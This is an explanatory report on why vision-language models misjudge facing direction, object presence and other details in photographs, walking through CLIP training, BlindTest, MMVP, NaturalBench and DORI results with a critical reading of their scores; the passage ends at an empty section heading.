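# What vision-language models miss in photographs: facing direction, ordinary objects and missing parts

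## How a vision-language model reads a photograph, and what counts as a blind spot

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. Some researchers call it a multimodal large language model. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are VLMs, as are many that anyone can download. People use them to read receipts, explain charts and describe photographs, and the answers are mostly right. But the models sometimes make mistakes about things a person sees at a glance, such as which way a dog faces, whether there is a cup on the table, or whether a chair has lost a leg. Researchers have documented such errors for several years and still disagree about the cause, partly because an error can arise at several points between the photograph and the answer.

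### From photograph to answer

Suppose that someone uploads a phone photograph of a dog on a lawn, 4,032 pixels wide and 3,024 high, and asks "Is the dog facing left or right?" (The question is a real test item, from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), a study of pairs of photographs that an image encoder confuses.)

The photograph is usually shrunk first. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, limits both the longer edge of an image and the number of pieces it may fill, and its software scales down anything larger. At standard resolution the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 pieces, which brings the phone photograph down to roughly 1,270 by 950 pixels. If the dog's head was 100 pixels across in the original, it is now about 31. For Claude models with high-resolution input, the limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 pieces, and the head is about 55 pixels across.

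The pieces are patches, small squares that the software cuts the image into. Claude's patches measure 28 by 28 pixels. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* divides an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 32 rows of 32 patches, so each is 32 pixels wide. At standard resolution, the dog's head is about as big as one patch. Older encoders received much less detail. One of those tested in *Eyes Wide Shut?* takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels as 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and the same head would fill about half a patch.

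An image encoder, which is a neural network, then turns each patch into a list of numbers. It mixes information between patches, so the list for the patch with the dog's nose can also reflect where the tail is. Facing direction depends on this kind of relation, because a single patch of fur is not enough to determine it.

A language model cannot use these lists directly, so a smaller network, the connector, converts them into image tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes two common designs. In the open model LLaVA-1.5, the connector converts the lists one by one, so each patch keeps its own token. In BLIP-2 and Qwen-VL, it condenses them into a fixed number of tokens, whatever the picture contains. The software then places the image tokens before the words of the question, and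 the language model processes the whole sequence and produces an answer one token at a time.

The system chooses that answer using the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. If the model gives "left" 55% and "right" 45%, a system set to pick the most likely word prints "left", just as it would if the probability were 99%.

In the usual design, called late fusion, the encoder processes the image before the question plays any part. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, suspect that this explains some errors, because the encoder can't process the dog's head in more detail when the question is about it. The design has since changed somewhat. Alibaba's Qwen team trained its Qwen3.5 models of February 2026 on text and images together, which it calls early fusion, though these models still have a separate image encoder.

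### What CLIP learns from captions

Most open VLMs of 2023 and 2024 used a ready-made encoder called CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP was trained on a huge collection of web images and the text that accompanied them. One of its two networks turns an image into a single list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length.

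Training uses batches of N images and their N captions. For each batch, the software computes the N × N similarities between the images' lists and the captions' lists, then converts each image's row of similarities into shares that add up to 1. The penalty for an image is −ln(p), where p is its own caption's share. The penalty is about 0.1 for a share of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a share of 0.1. The software does the same calculation for each caption against all the images. It then adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the total penalty.

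So training rewards the encoder for making each image easy to match with its own caption among the others in the batch. If the caption is "our dog at the beach" and the others are about a wedding, a bus and a bowl of soup, detecting the dog and the beach is enough. If the batch contains a second dog on a beach, its colour or the ball in its mouth may help to tell the two images apart, but the direction it faces will help only if a caption mentions it, and captions rarely do. An encoder could therefore lose facing direction altogether and still do almost as well in training.

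This argument about what training rewards doesn't show that the information is gone, because a network can retain information it wasn't rewarded for keeping. But *Eyes Wide Shut?* examines the photographs that CLIP confuses and concludes that the encoder focuses too much on the general meaning of a scene and neglects its details.

### Where the word "blind" came from

The word caught on in July 2024 with BlindTest, the set of drawings used in Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues' paper. They wanted something like an optician's test, which would require no reasoning and little knowledge, so they drew lines, circles and squares for seven tasks. They tested four leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

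| Task in BlindTest | Random guessing | Average of the four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the crossings of two bent lines | 33.3% | 56.8% |
| Do two circles touch or overlap? | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Which letter of a word has a red oval around it? | 5.8% | 79.4% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.0% | 39.4% |
| Count overlapping pentagons (same task) | 20.0% | 31.0% |
| Count squares nested in each other | 25.0% | 75.0% |
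| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.6% | 47.4% |
| Count the paths between two subway stations | 33.3% | 48.9% |

The overall average was 58.07%, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 77.84%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues compared these figures with an expected 100% for people, which they assumed rather than measured, though the assumption is fairly safe. The errors came mostly from shapes that touched or were close together. When the circles were spaced clearly apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's counting accuracy rose from 66% to 100%. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a group of more than five circles, it answered "5" in 99.74% of cases, apparently because of the familiar Olympic rings.

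A later version of the paper added an analysis of two small open models. The team trained linear probes on the output of the models' image encoders. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, used to predict one fact. The probes solved the two-circle and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. So in these models the encoders' output contained the necessary information and the errors arose later, although the probes had the advantage of training on exactly this kind of drawing.

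An early abstract compared the models' sight at best to that of a short-sighted person, and at worst to that of a clever blind person who guesses. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the comparison and objected to it. He found the failures interesting and worth knowing about, but didn't think they justified calling the models blind in general. The published abstract omits the comparison, but the title is unchanged.

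Newer models score much higher on these drawings. Qwen reports 96.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for GPT-5-mini. Qwen does not describe its scoring, so these figures may not be exactly comparable with the 58.07% from 2024.

These results don't establish whether models read photographs well or badly. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) points out that BlindTest uses plain drawings so that a model gets no help from context or from what is usually true. Photographs are full of both, which can help or mislead a model. The tasks are also difficult in different ways. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues note that even a person would find it hard to put the exact gap between two circles into words, whereas "the dog faces left" is an ordinary sentence, and a dog alone on a lawn doesn't overlap with anything. Encoders train mostly on natural images, so a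 model may do badly on line drawings because they are unfamiliar, or it may do well because its makers trained it on thousands of similar drawings, which are easy to generate. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues treat overlooked objects in real photographs and errors about facing direction as separate problems that earlier work had found.

### Blind spots in photographs

In this report, a blind spot is an error that recurs across many images and concerns something plainly visible that people almost always get right. Misreading a licence plate six pixels wide doesn't count, because the plate isn't plainly visible. Where possible, human accuracy should be measured from actual answers, as in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, where people answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A single screenshot of an error isn't enough to establish a blind spot, because the error could be due to chance.

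A model can wrongly answer that a visible thing is absent (a miss) or that an absent thing is present (a false report, often called a hallucination). A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error. In BlindTest, when two circles overlapped by a twentieth of their diameter, GPT-4o was right 97% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64%. When a gap of the same width separated them, GPT-4o fell to 18% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 82%. GPT-4o tended to answer yes, so it reported overlaps that weren't there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer no and missed real ones. A test needs images both with and without the thing in question, because a model that always answers yes never misses anything.

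"Orientation" causes more confusion, because studies use the word for at least three things:

- Facing direction is where an object's front points: left, right, toward the camera or away from it.
- In-plane rotation is a turn of the flat picture, or of something in it, like the hand of a clock.
- Mirror reversal swaps the left and right sides of the picture.

The three tasks overlap, but success at one says little about success at another. Mirroring a photograph turns a left-facing dog into a right-facing one, which gives researchers an easy way to make matched pairs. But a dog that looks into the camera still does so after mirroring, and rotating the picture won't show its back. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found in preliminary trials that GPT-4o did very well on eye charts, including the "tumbling E", a letter E printed with its arms pointing up, down, left or right. That chart tests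 in-plane rotation of a single letter on a white background, so the result doesn't show whether the model can tell which way a photographed dog is facing. Questions about direction also need to specify whose left they mean. A dog facing the camera has its left side on the viewer's right, so an ambiguous question can make a correct answer look wrong.

### How to read a score

A score is hard to interpret without its chance level, the score that random guessing would earn, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. In BlindTest, the models scored higher on the two circles (86.7%) than on the circled letter (79.4%), but random guessing would get half of the circle questions right and only about one in seventeen of the letter questions. When scores are measured as a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, the models did better on the letter (78%) than on the circles (73%).

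Many tests of photographs use paired scoring, in which a model earns a point only if it answers correctly for both images of a pair, such as one dog facing left and another facing right. Random guessing gets both right ½ × ½ = ¼ of the time, so the chance level is 25%. A model that always answers "left" gets half the individual questions right but no pairs, so a score well below 25% often means that the model gave the same answer to both images. Paired scores are generally lower than ordinary ones. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets both images right in 81% of pairs.

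Random guessing is the lowest baseline, however, and a model can often beat it without any image. The DatologyAI team (2026) found in *DatBench* that up to 70% of the questions in some tests were answerable with the image removed, and that up to 42% of the examples in certain datasets had wrong labels or ambiguous content. Even where the image does matter, a model may need little of it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) deleted a substantial share of the image tokens in open models, and scores on a widely used hallucination test hardly changed. The models did use the image, but they relied on fine detail less than their accuracy had suggested. Pairing photographs that have opposite answers is a partial remedy, because the same guess about what dogs usually do cannot be right for both.

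### Four proposed causes

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the blind spots that remain. First, the image encoder may drop the detail, so that two visibly different photographs reach the language model as nearly the same numbers. Second, the object may have too few pixels left after resizing, an explanation Zhang and colleagues pursue for small details. Third, the detail may survive the encoder but get lost in the readout, the step that turns internal numbers into an answer, as *Readout Blindness* (2026) argues for spatial direction. Fourth, the training captions may omit the detail, which gives the encoder and the language model little chance to learn it. More than one explanation can apply to the same error. For example, an encoder might drop the direction a dog faces partly because the training captions never include it.

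## Pairs of photographs that an image encoder confuses

The best-known evidence that the image encoder drops visible detail comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, which Tong, Liu and colleagues published in January 2024. They searched for pairs of photographs that look clearly different to a person but that CLIP turns into nearly the same numbers, then asked VLMs about the differences. The models they tested are now outdated, but researchers still use their test, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns).

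### How the researchers chose the pairs

CLIP encodes each image as a list of numbers. Tong and colleagues compared the lists for two images, a and b, using their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the lists are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. If two photographs look different but their lists have a cosine similarity close to 1, CLIP has probably encoded at least one of them ambiguously.

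The team used a second encoder, DINOv2, to find pairs that look different without checking millions of them by eye. DINOv2 was trained on images without captions, and earlier work had found that encoders of this kind retain more visual detail. The team took images from two large collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs.

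The researchers then noted the details that CLIP had missed in each pair and wrote simple questions about them, such as whether a butterfly's wings are closer to open or closed. The test has 150 pairs and 300 questions. The models received each question separately, so they couldn't compare the two photographs. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so random guessing would score 25% on average.

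### How people and models scored

Four volunteers answered the 300 questions in random order, with an average accuracy of 95.7%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, got 38.7% of the pairs right. Google's Gemini was the only other model above 25%. LLaVA-1.5 reached 24.7%. The original LLaVA reached only 6.0%, which suggests that it usually gave the same answer for both photographs in a pair.

The human score is the percentage of single questions answered correctly, though, while the models' scores are the percentage of pairs with both answers right. A person who gets 95.7% of 300 questions right makes about 13 mistakes. If each mistake falls in a different pair, the paired score is about 91%, and if the mistakes always come two to a pair, it is about 96%. Either way, GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind.

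Tong and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the questions caused the errors. GPT-4V scored 40.3% when they swapped the order of the two options, and 37.3% when they replaced the labels (a) and (b) with (1) and (2). They concluded that the problem was the model's vision, not its language. The check doesn't establish this, because it only rules out a strong preference for the first option or for a certain label. A model that associates butterflies with open wings will choose "open" wherever the word appears.

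### Nine visual patterns

To find out what kinds of detail were involved, the team gave the questions and options to GPT-4 and asked it for general patterns, which produced a list of nine. They then built a second test, MMVP-VLM, for encoders with no language model attached. It has 15 pairs of photographs for each pattern, and the team added a few questions where MMVP didn't supply enough.

Each pair comes with two short descriptions, say of a dog facing left and a dog facing right. The encoder scores how similar each description is to each photograph, and it gets the pair right only if the correct photograph scores higher for both descriptions. The table shows how many of 15 pairs two encoders got right at two input sizes. One is OpenAI's CLIP, and the other is SigLIP, a later encoder of the same general type. Random guessing would get between three and four pairs right on average.

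| Pattern | What the questions ask about | CLIP, 224 pixels | CLIP, 336 pixels | SigLIP, 224 pixels | SigLIP, 384 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orientation and direction | Which way something faces or moves | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Presence of specific features | Whether a certain element is in the image | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| State and condition | Whether a flag is blowing, or the ground is wet | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
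| Quantity and count | How many objects or features there are | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Positional and relational context | Where things are in relation to each other | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Color and appearance | What color something is | 8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Structural and physical characteristics | An object's build and physical attributes | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Text | Words or symbols in the image | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
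| Viewpoint and perspective | Where the photographer stood | 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| All nine patterns (of 135) | | 26 | 27 | 51 | 50 |

The team tested ten versions of CLIP-type encoders, with 428 million to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The best, DFN, with about a billion parameters, got 39.3% of all pairs right, and the largest got 33.3%. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two patterns, color and state.

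Higher resolution did not improve scores on orientation. OpenAI's encoder fell from 13.3% to 0% when the input grew from 224 to 336 pixels, SigLIP fell from 26.7% to 20% and DFN fell from 20% to 13.3%. Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair accounts for 6.7 points. OpenAI's encoder lost two pairs and the others lost one each, which is too few to show that higher resolution does harm. A later study, *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025), lists OpenAI's encoder at 6.7% on orientation at 224 pixels, one pair fewer than the original result.

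There is stronger evidence that the encoders score low on orientation than that they differ from one another. Together, the ten encoders got 20 of 150 orientation attempts right, and guessing would have produced about 37. All ten were tested on the same 15 pairs, so these aren't 150 independent trials, but no encoder got more than four pairs right. A plausible reason is that CLIP encodes "a dog facing left" and "a dog facing right" almost identically, so the same photograph is the best match for both. The category also mixes facing direction with direction of movement. DORI, a test of object orientation covered in the next section, separates such questions.

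Tong and colleagues selected the CLIP-blind pairs using OpenAI's ViT-L-14, the encoder in the table's CLIP columns, so the test consists largely of photographs on which that encoder was already known to do badly. This puts it at a disadvantage against SigLIP and DFN, and probably explains some of SigLIP's lead (51 pairs to 26).

### Whether the encoder's errors cause the model's errors

To test whether an encoder's weaknesses carry over to a VLM that uses it, Tong and colleagues sorted the MMVP questions into the nine patterns and compared CLIP's score on each pattern with each VLM's. They measured the match with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. It was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both open models with CLIP-type encoders. The researchers took this as a sign that the weaknesses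 do carry over.

Nine points are weak evidence for this argument. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is 0.49 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.87, and 0.09 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.71. GPT-4V's correlation was only 0.31, but its interval, −0.45 to 0.81, overlaps both. Each point is also uncertain, because CLIP's score for a pattern depends on 15 pairs.

Even a firm correlation could arise because some patterns are harder for every system. Color, for example, is easier to judge than small text whatever the encoder. Google's Bard and Gemini correlated with CLIP at 0.79 and 0.72, about as strongly as InstructBLIP, although Google had not said that either used CLIP. The paper suggests that these models share CLIP's limitations, but the correlations could also come from patterns that are hard for any model.

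A more direct test keeps the encoder fixed and changes how its output is used. Li, Koh and Du (2024) did this in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, with OpenAI's 336-pixel CLIP encoder and three VLMs that use it unchanged. They rewrote the MMVP questions as descriptions. For CLIP they compared similarity scores, and for the VLMs they compared the probability of "Yes" when asked whether the image matches the description.

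| Reader of the same encoder | MMVP pairs correct | MMVP-VLM pairs correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP's own matching | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Phi-3-V-3.8B | 30.7% | 31.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.0% | 49.6% |
| LLaMA-3-V-8B | 50.0% | 49.6% |

So the encoder's output held more of the relevant detail than CLIP's matching could extract. CLIP matches captions against a single list of numbers that summarizes the whole image, while these VLMs use 576 lists, one for each patch of the image. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 to use only the summary list, its paired accuracy at telling left from right in photographs of two objects fell from 68.9% to 8.7%.

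This weakens the link between CLIP-blind pairs and blind VLMs. Tong and colleagues chose the pairs by comparing summary lists, and two photographs with similar summaries can still differ in their patches. The encoder may still cause some errors, because even LLaMA-3-V missed half of the pairs. But LLaVA-1.5 and LLaMA-3-V received the same visual information and scored 14 points apart on MMVP, so much of the difficulty arises after the encoder. Results from studies that probe the encoder's numbers directly also count against the encoder explanation, as the section on measurements inside the model describes.

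### Attempts to repair the encoder

If CLIP loses detail that DINOv2 retains, a VLM with access to both might do better. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tests this idea with a method called Mixture-of-Features. In the simpler version, the researchers replaced each number in CLIP's output with a weighted sum, α × CLIP + (1 − α) × DINOv2, and trained a LLaVA model on the result. They measured the effect on MMVP and LLaVA's own benchmark, which tests instruction following.

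| Share of DINOv2 in the mix | MMVP pairs correct | Instruction-following score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9% | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 62.5% | 15.0% | 76.4 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 87.5% | 16.5% | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

Increasing the share of DINOv2 features in the mixture with CLIP features improved answers about visual detail until the share reached 75%, but even the best mixture scored below chance. Each increase also made the model worse at following instructions. DINOv2's features are probably harder for the language model to use because its training, unlike CLIP's, doesn't tie them to language.

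The second version keeps both sets of image tokens and alternates them, so the language model receives one token from CLIP and one from DINOv2 for each place in the picture. This raised LLaVA's score from 5.5% to 16.7% with no loss in instruction-following. Doubling the number of tokens doesn't by itself explain the gain, because ordinary LLaVA's score rose only to 6.0% when the team gave it more tokens by increasing the image size.

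LLaVA-1.5, the stronger model, gained less. At the same image size, alternating tokens raised its score from 24.7% to 31.3%, which is ten more pairs. But this second version also had drawbacks on LLaVA-1.5, whose instruction-following score fell from 84.7 to 81.8 and whose score on a test of reading text in images fell from 61.3 to 58.7.

The researchers had also selected pairs that DINOv2 separates well, so adding DINOv2 to the model was likely to help on those pairs. They partly answered this objection by repeating the experiment with MAE, an encoder that was trained to fill in hidden parts of images and played no role in the selection. At the smaller image size, LLaVA-1.5 scored 27.3% with MAE and 28.0% with DINOv2, a difference of one pair.

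Later teams tried to retrain CLIP itself. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) aligns CLIP's embeddings with DINOv2's and reports gains of two to three points on MMVP-VLM, or three to four of the 135 pairs. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* uses long captions and pairs of edited images, and raises the score of OpenAI's encoder from 18.5% to 30.4%. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a further improvement to a method that trains the encoder with feedback from an image generator raised the score from 25.2% to 26.7%, or two more pairs. After almost three years of such work, OpenAI's 224-pixel encoder still scores only near or slightly above chance on this test.

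A better encoder score doesn't necessarily produce a better VLM. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained the encoder to an average of 24.2% on MMVP-VLM, compared with 19.0% for an earlier method trained on the same data. They then put a retrained encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without adjusting anything else and found no net change across eight VLM benchmarks. However, the language model and connector were trained on the old encoder's output, so this result is weak evidence of how a VLM trained from the start with the new encoder would perform.

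### Newer models on MMVP

VLMs have improved much faster on these photographs than the repaired versions of CLIP have. Wizwand's *vision understanding*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5 at 86.33% on MMVP. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-4V's 38.7%, which counts pairs. GPT-5's score must count single questions, because 86.33% is 259 of 300 questions but would be 129.5 of 150 pairs.

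One can still compare the models by counting mistakes. GPT-5 made 41 in 300 questions, about three times the average volunteer's 13. GPT-4V failed 92 pairs, with one or two mistakes in each, so it made between 92 and 184. If the questions were otherwise the same, GPT-5 closed between 65% and 84% of the gap in mistakes between GPT-4V and the average volunteer. GPT-5's 41 mistakes could fall one or two to a pair, so it answered both questions correctly in between 72.7% and 86.0% of pairs.

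Small open models have also improved a lot. Wizwand's *Vision-centric Reasoning on MMVP* lists a score of 78.33% for MiMo-VL-7B, a 2025 model with about 7 billion parameters. This score also counts single questions, but it means the model answered both questions correctly in at least 56.7% of pairs, well above GPT-4V.

Both figures come from a site that gathers other people's results, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Results in research papers are also hard to compare. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) keeps the original paired scoring, while *AMVICC* (2026) tests Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and nine other models on a modified version of the questions. MMVP has also been public since January 2024, so its questions may be in the training data of newer models.

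The progress also does not show what was wrong with the older models, because developers have changed encoders, image sizes, training data and language models all at once. Any of these changes could have helped.

### What selected pairs can't show, and a second test

Neither the old nor the new scores measure how often a VLM makes such errors on ordinary photographs. ImageNet alone contains more than a million images, which makes hundreds of billions of possible pairs, while MMVP has 150 pairs, chosen because CLIP confuses them. A model could score 38.7% on those pairs and still make such errors very rarely elsewhere. The test also has no questions about details that both CLIP and DINOv2 lose, because pairs that differ only in those details don't pass the DINOv2 threshold.

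*NaturalBench* (2024) offers a much larger set of photographs, with 7,600 questions in English. It also selects its photographs, but by a different method. It starts from captioned photographs and looks for two whose captions CLIP-type models mix up, for example by rating a photograph as more similar to the other one's caption than to its own. For one of the two photo collections, a pair qualified only if both OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 made such an error. Annotators then removed pairs where one caption fitted both photographs.

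GPT-4 received the two captions and wrote questions with opposite answers for the two images. Two annotators checked every answer, and the team kept a question only if both annotators agreed. Because the questions come from captions, a detail that captions leave out is unlikely to appear in the test. Facing direction is probably one such detail, though part of the set has captions of more than 100 words, which include more detail.

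Each test item combines two photographs with two questions, which gives four answers. The strictest score counts an item only if all four are right, so random guessing gets about 6% (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). A separate group of three people provided the human scores.

| | Single questions | Same question right for both photographs | All four answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
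| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4V | 75.0% | 52.5% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% |

On the strictest score, GPT-4V trailed people by 65.9 points, and o3, released in April 2025, trailed them by 37.0. That closes about 44% of the gap, a smaller share than GPT-5 closed on MMVP, though o3 is also the older model. The table stops in 2025, so it doesn't cover the stronger models of 2026. Among the spatial skills that the team labelled, orientation was harder than nearness or relative position. For example, GPT-4o had trouble with a question about whether two people are looking in the same direction.

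The researchers also examined why models fail and found that many repeat the same answer across photographs, often "Yes". They then changed how probable "Yes" had to be to count as the model's answer, adjusting it for each question so that the model had to answer differently for the two photographs. With this change, GPT-4o got both right 94.0% of the time instead of 65.0%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 38.6% to 86.2%.

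Part of that gain is automatic, because a forced choice raises the chance level from 25% to 50%. The adjustment also requires knowing that the answers differ, which a user with one photograph doesn't know. Even so, LLaVA-1.5, which uses OpenAI's CLIP, usually gave "Yes" a higher probability for the photograph where "Yes" was correct. So for most of these pairs, the encoder preserved the difference between the photographs and that difference affected the model's output, but the model still answered wrongly because its bias toward one word was stronger.

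## Tests of which way an object faces

MMVP-VLM has only 15 pairs of photographs about orientation, and some of those are about movement. DORI (Discriminative Orientation Reasoning Intelligence) is much larger, with 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 13,652 images. In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2025) built it from 14 existing image collections and tested 26 models on it. About 37% of the images show real scenes, and the rest are computer renders.

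### What DORI asks

DORI has seven tasks. Each task has coarse questions, where the answer options are categories such as "toward the camera", and angular questions, where the options are usually in degrees.

| Task | Coarse question | Angular question | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| View parallelism | Does the object face the camera or away from it? | How far does its front turn away from the camera? | Rendered people, street photographs |
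| Directional facing | Does it face toward the camera, away, left or right? | Which precise direction, such as 30 degrees left? | Photographs |
| Single-axis rotation | Which way should it turn to face the camera soonest? | How many degrees clockwise? | Rendered furniture, photographed objects |
| Compound rotation | Around which axes did it turn between two images? | How far around each axis? | Renders |
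| Inter-object direction | How do two objects face relative to each other? | How far must one turn to face the other? | Rendered and real rooms |
| Viewer-scene direction | Did the object turn between two images? | How many degrees clockwise? | Renders |
| Canonical orientation | Is the picture the usual way up? | Which turn or flip would restore it? | Photographs, some turned or flipped |

Directional facing is the task closest to the question about the dog on the lawn. Its photographs come from two collections, COCO (everyday scenes) and Cityscapes (street scenes). A box marks the object in question. The prompt explains what counts as a front, lists five steps for the model to follow and gives two worked examples. The answer options always include "cannot be determined", which is correct for things without a front, such as a ball.

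Most of the correct answers in DORI come from 3D data that record how each object is turned. The COCO photographs have no such data, so people labelled them by hand. Three annotators checked these labels and all agreed in 96.7% of cases.

### How the newest models did

The best average over the seven tasks was 64.2% on the coarse questions and 42.9% on the angular ones. Random guessing would score 16.5% on the angular questions and, according to an earlier version of the study, 25.7% on the coarse ones. The best models were therefore about halfway from chance to a perfect score on the coarse questions, and about a third of the way on the angular ones.

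These averages combine tasks that models do well on with tasks on which they do no better than guessing. The table gives results for the four newest commercial models on four kinds of question. The paper's text also refers to GPT-5-Pro as GPT-5.5-Pro, so it is unclear which one the team tested.

| Kind of question | Random guessing | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
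| Directional facing, angular | 19.8% | 63.0% | 45.5% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| View parallelism, angular | 25.5% | 71.0% | 41.0% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| Inter-object direction, angular | 10.1% | 8.0% | 16.0% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Canonical orientation, coarse | 34.8% | 86.0% | 90.1% | 86.0% | 75.0% |

On directional facing, three of the four newer models got 60% to 65% of the angular questions right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got fewer than half. The newer models were well above chance and clearly better than the 2024 models GPT-4o, which scored 35.5%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 33.5%. The test did not include any of the strongest models of late 2026.

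Questions about two objects were much harder. To work out how far a sofa must turn to face a chair, a model has to find which way the sofa faces, then the direction from the sofa to the chair, then the angle between those two directions. Three of the four newest models scored about the same as guessing. They may still have been able to tell which way the sofa was facing, because a mistake at any of the three steps gives a wrong answer.

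### Which directions models confuse

Tasnim and colleagues looked for mistakes that recurred across models. They listed a confusion if it made up more than 5% of a model's wrong answers and appeared in at least three model designs. On the angular directional-facing questions, they found four:

| Correct answer | Model's answer | Reported rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 degrees left | Facing the camera | 15.6% |
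| Facing away | Facing the camera | 14.7% |
| 30 degrees right | Facing the camera | 13.7% |
| 30 degrees left | 30 degrees right | 8.3% |

Three of the four wrong answers are "facing the camera". Tasnim and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training images, which is plausible because people usually photograph things from the front. The fourth wrong answer, a swap of left and right, occurs at a lower rate.

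Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the last row. DORI also rescored the answers, giving half a point whenever a model swapped 30 degrees left with 30 degrees right. Scores on this task stayed the same, but they should have risen if models often made this mistake. The rescoring may have covered different models than the list of confusions did. Either way, DORI is weak evidence that swapping left and right is a common error.

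### How far to trust DORI's scores

The commercial models answered only a random sample of 100 questions per task, while the open models also answered the full set. Some scores end in .5, which is impossible with 100 questions, so the sample for directional facing may have had 200. Either way, a score near 65% has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so the order of the top three models on this task could be due to chance.

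The sample also seems to have been harder than the full set. The open model Qwen3-32B got 59.2% of the angular directional-facing questions right on the full set but only 33.5% on the sample, a difference far too large to be sampling error. One possible reason is that the sample has a different mix of everyday photographs and street scenes. The commercial models might therefore have scored well above 65% on the full set. Their sample scores are not comparable with the open models' full-set scores, and comparing them would make Qwen3-32B look almost as good as GPT-5-mini.

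The comparison with people is also flawed, because the human experts chose among only three options: the correct answer, "cannot be determined" and one random wrong answer. The angular questions for models had up to 16 options. Fourteen experts answered 50 questions of each type and got up to 98% right. On the three-option version, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 80% of the angular directional-facing questions right, compared with 39% in the main test. With the same options for both, the best commercial model was about 17 points behind the experts on average, a much smaller gap than the one between 98% and 42.9%.

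Lower odds of guessing correctly also explain most of the drop in accuracy across models, from 42.5% with three options to 26% with five and 6% with sixteen. Random guessing would score 33%, 20% and 6%, so the models were only slightly better than chance even with three options. Tasnim and colleagues instead conclude that larger sets of options strain the models' reasoning.

The prompts may also have caused errors. One view-parallelism question is about how far an object's front "deviates from being parallel to the camera plane". Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly described the object as having its back to the camera, then chose 0 to 15 degrees, which DORI counts as wrong. The answer is reasonable if the question is read literally, because the front of an object with its back to the camera is parallel to the camera plane. The model therefore misunderstood the question rather than the picture, although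 a careful reader could have got it right from one of the prompt's examples, which explains that a car seen from behind counts as 135 to 180 degrees.

LLaVA-1.6-13B's score on DORI's angular directional-facing questions dropped to almost 0% when the explanations and examples were removed from the prompt. Guessing would have scored about 20%, so the model probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. Other models did better on some tasks without the long prompt. DORI scores therefore reflect both how well a model sees and how well it follows detailed instructions, especially for small models.

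Some published scores changed a great deal between versions of the paper. On the coarse canonical-orientation questions, six commercial models scored between 5% and 22% in the earlier version and between 78% and 93% in the current one. The scoring has probably changed, and readers should disregard the older averages (54.2% coarse and 45.0% angular).

### People, furniture and renders

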